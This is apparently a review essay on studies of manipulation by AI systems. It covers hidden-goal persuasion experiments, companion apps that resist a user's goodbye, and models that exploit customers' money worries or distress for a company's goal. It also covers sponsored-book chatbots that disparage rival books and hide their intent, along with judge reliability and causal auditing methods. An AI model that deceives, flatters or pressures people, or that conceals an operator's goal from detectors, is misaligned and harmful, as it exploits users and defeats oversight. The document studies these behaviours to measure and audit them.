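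Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the topic might be police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For about half of this group, the researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative cues. For the rest, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or make up information.

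Participants then gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the person's surroundings (such as the media or people they know), sowing doubt about their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They drew on the 2024 list and consulted outside experts about which cues most threaten people's ability to deliberate. They did not select defaults, anchors or decoys.

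A judge model searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. The researchers also ran conversations with simulated participants, and the rates more than doubled, to 64.5 and 22.3 per cent. Benchmarks that rely on simulated users may therefore overstate how often real people encounter these cues.

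The table shows how many participants switched to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured, out of those who started on the other side.

| Subject | Read cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to use the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether instructing Gemini to use manipulative cues changed people's beliefs and behaviour, measuring two outcomes for each in three subjects. The instruction made a significant difference to three of the twelve outcomes. All three concerned beliefs, and there was no significant effect on behaviour. In public policy, Gemini used the cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but the difference in outcome, 46 against 49 per cent, was not statistically significant. The instruction did make a difference in health, but the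 judge checked only the policy conversations for cues, so we don't know how many the health conversations contained.

One explanation is that Gemini persuaded people mainly with ordinary arguments, which it could use in both conditions. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't separate the effect of manipulation from that of good reasons. The results also varied by country. For example, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them became firmer in their initial view.

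Akbulut and colleagues also tested which cues correlated with changes of mind. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards Gemini's side. Those whose conversations contained attacks on an out-group, or doubts about the participant's surroundings, were more likely to do so. The cues may not have caused these differences. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. A participant who distrusted the news may have prompted Gemini to criticise it, and may also have been easier to persuade. The researchers tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some correlations could be due to chance.

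### How reliable the judges are

The propensity figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues found that their judge matched outside experts' labels on 94.8 per cent of clear examples. They then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with two people labelling each response. The judge matched these labels only 57.3 per cent of the time.

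Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' labels scored 0.15 against the judge's and −0.046 against the lay labellers'. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge had captured something more stable than lay opinion, but 0.15 is very low.

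Part of the difficulty is that the categories are hard to apply consistently. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers a related task, classifying how AI models respond when a user disagrees with them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52 between the AI judge and a human expert and 0.54 between two human experts. A better judge would not help much if trained people apply the same definition differently. AI judges are still useful for broad comparisons. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a judge's ratings of manipulative conversations correlated at 0.57 with human ratings, and both the judge and the human raters could tell the manipulative conversations from the controls.

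Using several judges gives some protection against the quirks of any one. Kran and colleagues used Claude, Gemini and GPT models as judges, and found that the Gemini judge detected less brand bias in Gemini's responses than the other two did.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Raters agree much more when the tactic is specific and the user's wishes are clear. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer AI friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o hold short conversations with six popular apps and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified all 1,200. Their agreement was at least 0.91 for every app.

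On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies used emotional manipulation to try to keep the user from leaving. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and is run by a public benefit corporation, never did so. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. About one in eight described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

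The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people, who each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received a randomly chosen reply. After a neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Even after the least effective tactic, the plea "Please don't leave, I need you!", they sent 0.93 messages. Random assignment let the researchers attribute these differences to the replies, which Akbulut and colleagues could not do for individual cues.

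Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer and wrote more after the "one more thing" line. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain either effect. Many people replied out of politeness, though, and in a coded sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. The setting was somewhat artificial, because participants said goodbye when the experiment told them to and may have had nowhere else to be.

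The most effective tactic appeals to curiosity, which is not usually considered a bias, so the bias criterion doesn't clearly explain what is wrong with it. The revised criterion does better, because "One more thing" normally indicates that someone has something to add, and an app that sends the phrase to everyone who tries to leave makes it a less reliable sign of that. The phrase is also hard to police through complaints. In a further experiment, people who read about an imaginary app recognised the line as manipulative but were no more inclined to quit than those who saw a neutral goodbye. Messages about restraint or need made people much more inclined to quit.

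### When the same words can help or exploit

An AI assistant can have an honest reason to mention money to a customer who is short of it, but it can also use the shortage to sell something. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with 15 models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

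They built 540 such scenarios. For each model, they first found out which option it recommended, then made the other option the company's hidden goal. They also wrote each customer's message in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". If the goal raises the share of replies that use the customer's finances to persuade them by 15 percentage points for poor customers but only 5 for comfortable ones, the model's targeting of poverty is the difference, 10 percentage points.

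Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. The nine open models targeted money worries by 10.4 points on average, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so by 21.6. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did, but was less likely to use money to persuade a customer who was short of it. Models mostly offered relief to people in distress, told people worried about money that a cost was a saving or an investment, and told people with nobody to talk to that they could rely on the model.

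Jiang and colleagues then tested whether an outsider could spot these replies by reading the conversation. General-purpose models given only a description of what to look for distinguished exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with at most 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Smaller models trained on labelled examples reached 79 per cent from the reply alone and 83 per cent when they also read the customer's message.

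The customer's message matters because comforting and exploiting sentences use mostly the same words. The researchers replaced the customer's sentence with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. In those cases, a detector that read only the replies did no better than chance, while one that read both sides of the conversation was right 96.1 per cent of the time.

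It is harder to detect whether the company is responsible for the exploitation. When the researchers told the models to hide the goal, detectors could still detect exploitation but could barely detect whether a company had set a goal. One human annotator identified the source correctly in only 56 per cent of these cases, and another in 66 per cent. Training a detector on several styles of concealment helped considerably, but a company could invent another style.

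Even a good detector raises many false alarms if exploitation is rare. Suppose the travel company checks 2,000 sales messages, 100 of which exploit a customer's worry, with a detector that is right 83 per cent of the time on both kinds. It will flag 83 of the 100 and 323 of the other 1,900, so about four in five flagged messages will be innocent. The company would need people to read the flagged messages along with the customers' side of the conversation.

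### What a transcript leaves out

A judge using the eight cues might well flag "only 2 rooms left", since Akbulut and colleagues define false urgency as pressing people to act by stressing a time limit or creating a sense of scarcity. Whether the urgency is false depends on how many rooms the hotel has left, which the transcript doesn't show.

The ticked insurance box may not appear in the transcript, because it is part of the page. Each price alert might look harmless to a judge, because if anything keeps the traveller checking, it is the alerts' irregular timing. An assistant that used both tactics could still have a propensity score of zero.

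A high score can also mislead. The assistant might mention the room count in every conversation because it learned early on that such conversations ended in bookings, even if travellers now ignore the count. Testing whether the count still increases bookings would require withholding it from some travellers.

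## Testing which tactic caused the change

Suppose the booking company finds in its logs that 34 per cent of travellers who saw "only 2 rooms left" went on to book, compared with 16 per cent of those who didn't see it. The notice may still have had no effect. Say that half of travellers are keen to book, and that 40 per cent of keen travellers and 10 per cent of the others book whether or not they see the notice. If the assistant has learned to recognise keen travellers, and shows the notice to 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others, the company will find exactly these figures.

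Transcripts also can't show which tactic caused the change. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of the techniques chatbots use in everyday conversations, cautions that finding a technique in a message doesn't mean the message was persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds. Total hotel bookings don't identify the cause either, because a strong cue and a good hotel can produce the same number.

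### Letting chance decide who sees the notice

The company can solve this problem by showing the notice to randomly chosen travellers. Keen travellers will then be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in bookings must come from the notice or from luck. Suppose the notice is false this time, because the hotel has forty rooms left, and the company tests three versions of the page.

| What travellers see | Share who book |
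|---|---|
| No notice | 20% |
| "Only 2 rooms left" | 32% |
| "Only 2 rooms left", with a link to the hotel's live room count | 22% |

The notice raises bookings by 12 points when travellers can't check it and by 2 points when they can. So 10 of the 12 points depend on a false belief about the rooms. The other 2 may come from travellers who didn't follow the link, or from travellers who learned the truth and still reacted to the wording.

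Most of the effect in this example therefore comes from deception, and the bias criterion would explain at most a small part of what went wrong. If the notice were true, the link would only confirm it, so the company would instead have to tell one group the missing fact, that forty similar hotels have space. If bookings in that group fell back towards 20 per cent, the notice had worked largely by leaving this fact out.

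The calculation assumes that the link only corrects the belief. Some travellers who catch the company lying may leave in disgust, in which case the 10 points include the effect of lost trust. The groups also have to be large. With 1,000 travellers in each, the 12-point effect has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the 2-point effect could easily be due to chance. Detecting an effect that small would take about 6,500 travellers in each group.

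De Freitas and colleagues used random assignment to test how companion apps' responses to a goodbye affect people. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, they also varied how long people had chatted beforehand. The message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people about as long after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it seems to work without much of a relationship. This would have been hard to tell from the apps' transcripts, because people who chat for longer are probably also fonder of the app.

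### A chatbot that sells books

No test of this kind on a real booking assistant appears to have been published, but an experiment at Princeton came close. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models (Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5).

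| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

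Each participant is scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and people who noticed no promotion score zero. The detection score is the average over all participants.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who picked a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, with no significant difference between the five models. Only 22.3 per cent of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although four in five of those who did could identify the favoured books.

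The labels did little, much as warning people about a default leaves part of its effect in place. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant, but labels could still be useful, because the margin of error allows a fall of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

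After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Most of those who had kept their book still did. The share who kept it fell by about 5 points in each group that had talked to a persuading chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points among people who had used the search page.

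Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. The evidence for this is limited, because most participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost several dollars. Sponsored books were also no worse than the others, so a reader who felt manipulated could still be happy with the book. A harder test would have chatbots promote a worse option, such as a hotel that pays commission because it can't fill its rooms.

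### Warnings and faint praise

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven strategies, six that make a book more attractive and five that make it less attractive. Three AI models then labelled the books' descriptions in all 1,207 conversations with persuading chatbots, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. Their labels agreed closely with the human ones (a kappa of 0.88). Agreement is usually much lower when raters label manipulation. It was probably higher here because the strategies are narrower and each judge could compare a description with the book's catalogue entry.

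The researchers measured how much more often a chatbot applied each strategy to one kind of book, sponsored or rival, than to the other. When the chatbot was openly persuasive, it used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for rival books, and linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. It gave rival books caveats and warnings 55 points more often, and perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Plainly false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

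Salvi and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which tries to divide an effect among the routes by which it came about. For each strategy, *a* is how much a change in the chatbot's instructions changed its use of the strategy, and *b* is how much more often people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot used the strategy more. The formula is:

total effect = direct effect + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₁b₁₁

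The direct effect is the part of the effect that the eleven strategies don't account for. Warnings about rival books had the largest *b*, at 20.9 points, which is the predicted difference between a chatbot that treats all the books alike and one that warns about every rival and no sponsored book. Flat descriptions of rivals came next at 18.9 points, followed by personalisation at 11.8.

The formula helps explain why the chatbot that hid its intent was 20.5 points less persuasive than the open one. The gap in flat descriptions shrank by 34 points, from 42 to 8, which corresponds to about 6.4 points of persuasion (0.34 × 18.9). The same calculation gives about 3.6 points for warnings and 3.8 for personalisation. Together, the eleven strategies, some of which had slightly negative effects, account for 11.8 of the 20.5 points.

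### Why these are associations

The researchers can treat *a* as causal because they gave each chatbot its instructions. The other number in each product may not be causal, because the chatbot decided how to describe the books in each conversation, partly in response to what the reader wrote. For example, the chatbot may give more warnings about the rival books to readers who ask only for "something fun", and those readers may also be readier to take whatever it recommends. Conversations with more warnings would then end more often in a sponsored choice even if the warnings had no effect.

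Reading *b* as causal requires assuming that, among conversations with the same model and instructions, nothing unmeasured affects both how the chatbot treats the books and what the reader chooses. Salvi and colleagues say they can't fully rule out such a factor, so they call their coefficients partial associations. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would contain the same mixture of readers.

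Mediation analysis also can't assess a tactic that a chatbot uses all the time. Superlatives had no significant association with people's choices, but almost every conversation contained them, so there were few conversations without them for comparison. They could still account for much of the chatbots' effect. The analysis also covers only the chatbots with instructions to persuade, so it can't explain the 34-point jump from a neutral chatbot to a persuasive one.

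A randomised experiment could settle this. Some chatbots would be made to describe every book at equal length, and others to give no warnings or to apply the same standard to all the books. If the rate of sponsored choices fell to 45 per cent without the warnings, the warnings caused about 16 percentage points of the effect, even if some kinds of reader attract more warnings than others.

If warnings and flat descriptions do cause the effect, they will be hard to fit into a list of textbook biases. A warning that a novel starts slowly is good advice when it's true, and a dull description doesn't trigger a well-known error the way a pre-ticked box might. The chatbot misleads by comparison, mentioning one book's slow start but not another's. A reader who assumes that it judges all books by the same standard, and so avoids the ones it seems unenthusiastic about, makes a reasonable inference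 from a source that is no longer reliable.

The revised criterion, under which corrupting a cue is illegitimate, therefore fits these results better than the bias criterion. The booking assistant could also corrupt a cue by mentioning street noise only for hotels that pay no commission. Someone reading a single description would find nothing wrong with it.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI assistants. Participants considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One assistant was neutral, another had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option 12.8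 per cent of the time with the neutral assistant, 42.3 per cent with the hidden goal alone, and 41.5 per cent with the hidden goal and the tactics. In the purchases, the rate was about 60 per cent for both assistants with a hidden goal.

The list of tactics therefore produced no detectable increase in harmful choices. Tactics may still matter, because the assistant given only a goal could use them unprompted, and 233 people are too few to reveal a modest difference. But the result suggests that a company could get much of the effect by changing the assistant's goal, without choosing a bias to exploit. Even with the list, the assistant used urgency in only 3 per cent of its replies about purchases.

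### Packing a conversation with claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger experiments comparing tactics in politics. In them, 19 models discussed 707 issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. One told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, show that other people agreed, or provide plenty of facts and evidence.

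The prompt to provide facts moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first asks about and listens to the other person's views. Giving the model information about the person added 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1.

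The researchers then counted 466,769 checkable claims across the conversations. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They also estimated the average number of claims for every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation, and checked how well this average predicted the change in people's opinions. It accounted for 44 per cent of the variation that the combinations could explain, and for 75 per cent among models that AI companies had already trained extensively.

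This analysis avoids the main weakness of the bookshop results. It compares averages across randomly formed groups, so a talkative or gullible participant can't make one prompt look better than another. But the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make a model sound more confident or stay closer to the subject. With only eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain, with an estimate of 0.76 and a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99.

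The extra claims were less reliable. When prompted to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent with other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent were inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information in one test, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

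In the test with made-up information, false evidence persuaded people about as well as better evidence did, which casts doubt on the conclusion that people respond to reasons and that biases matter little. Some participants may have weighed each claim but been unable to check it. Others may have used a rule such as "a side with this much to say probably has a point", which works reasonably well when the other side is a person who has to look things up, but badly when it is a machine that can produce claims without limit. We can't tell which of these happened from the number of claims.

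The results also may not transfer to shopping. In the bookshop, the chatbots used *less* analytical language about sponsored books than about the rest. A hotel-booking assistant has only a few facts to offer about each hotel and may depend more on how it compares the hotels.

### Taking out the facts

If facts cause the change in belief, removing them should make the change smaller. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this in conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked to an AI that argued against it, and rated their confidence again. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers changed one feature of this procedure at a time.

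In one version, the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. In others, they presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or had it write replies about half as long. Another replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the person's own reasons. The effect persisted in all these versions and shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or arguments.

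Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, similarly removed facts from chatbots' arguments before elections in Canada and Poland. Canadians who talked to a chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre became 7.2 points more likely to say they would vote for him. When the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence, the shift was 2.5 points. But the restriction made no significant difference to voting intentions when the chatbot supported Mark Carney or either Polish candidate.

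Removing one feature at a time can also mislead. Suppose 20 per cent of travellers book when they see no message, and 30 per cent book when they see a room count, "8 people are looking at this hotel", or both. If the company shows both and then removes either one, bookings stay at 30 per cent, and a careless analyst would conclude that neither matters. Finding the 10-point effect requires four groups, which see neither message, one, the other, or both.

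Experiments can also miss small effects. Costello and colleagues sized their first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so a feature that contributed a tenth of it would probably have looked irrelevant. Telling an AI to leave out facts changes the rest of its replies too, because it has to fill them with something else.

### Sounding certain

Information may not explain why models often persuade people better than humans do. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for succeeding. People followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and the human 59.9 per cent. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the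 answers right. Accuracy fell to 55 per cent when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62 per cent when humans did.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the partners' wording. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human partners, but in a mediation analysis that included five features at once, only the use of words expressing the highest degree of certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", had a significant indirect effect. Liu and colleagues treat this finding with caution because they counted the words without looking at how the partners used them, and the words may stand in for some other feature of AI writing. DeepSeek v3, which they tested later, used such words even more often than Claude but was no more persuasive than humans overall.

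If certainty does cause the difference, this is a good example of people using a heuristic where it doesn't fit. Among people, confidence is some evidence of knowledge, partly because those who bluff lose their reputation, but a model can sound certain about anything. Participants did learn, however. After they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent before.

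### Looking inside the model

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for persuasion strategies in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to estimate from a small Llama model's activations whether the persuader in a conversation was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. Compared with asking the Llama model directly, the probes ran much faster and gave an overall mix of strategies closer to a stronger model's estimate.

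This is only a start for an auditor of the booking assistant. "Only 2 rooms left" doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. The labels were also uncertain, since GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly (kappa 0.33). And the Llama model was reading conversations that other models or people had written, so the probes show that a model can represent a credibility appeal when it reads one, but not what led the persuader to make it.

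Steering comes closer to testing causes. A researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's activations and sees whether its output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes steering as one of the most direct ways to tell whether a feature causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a related method to produce texts for experiments, strengthening one internal feature while the model writes so that the versions ideally differ only in that feature. A company could use this to write the same hotel description with more and less urgency, though it would have to check that nothing else had changed.

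Steering shows how a feature changes the message, but measuring the message's effect on travellers still requires an experiment with them. Other work on model internals addresses a different question. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), for example, examines how persuasive text changes a model's own answers.

### What an auditor would need

Salvi and colleagues point out that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. For the booking assistant, four records would cover most of what an auditor needs to establish.

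| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The training objective, and the period over which the company measured it | Whether the assistant could gain by hurrying people or by building a habit |
| Every version of the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model | Whether someone told the assistant to favour certain hotels or hide that it does |
| Every variant of a message or page, with who saw it and how likely they were to see it | Which travellers the assistant singled out |
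| Results of withholding each cue at random | Whether the cue changed what people did |

The auditor can use the probabilities in the third record to correct for how the assistant chose who saw the notice. In the example with keen travellers, the assistant showed the notice to keen travellers with a probability of 0.8 and to others with a probability of 0.2. The auditor can weight each traveller by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received, which was either seeing the notice or not seeing it. The 400 keen travellers who saw the notice count 1.25 times each, and the 100 others who saw it count 5 times each. Bookings among those who saw the notice come to 160 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 250 out of a weighted 1,000, or 25 per cent. The same calculation for those who didn't see it also gives 25 per cent, which correctly shows that the notice had no effect.

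This comparison fails if the assistant always shows the notice to some kinds of traveller, because no similar travellers go without it. The company therefore has to withhold the notice from a few travellers at random, even when the assistant would have shown it. Suppose it does so for 5,000 of its 100,000 travellers a month. If the notice raises bookings from 20 to 32 per cent, the company loses about 600 bookings, less than 2 per cent of its total, and can estimate the effect to within about one percentage point.

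That average could still miss the effect of a notice that works on only 2 per cent of travellers. The company withheld the notice from about a hundred of these travellers, and a large effect would be obvious among them. But the auditor can identify them only if the logs include the assistant's predictions of who would respond.
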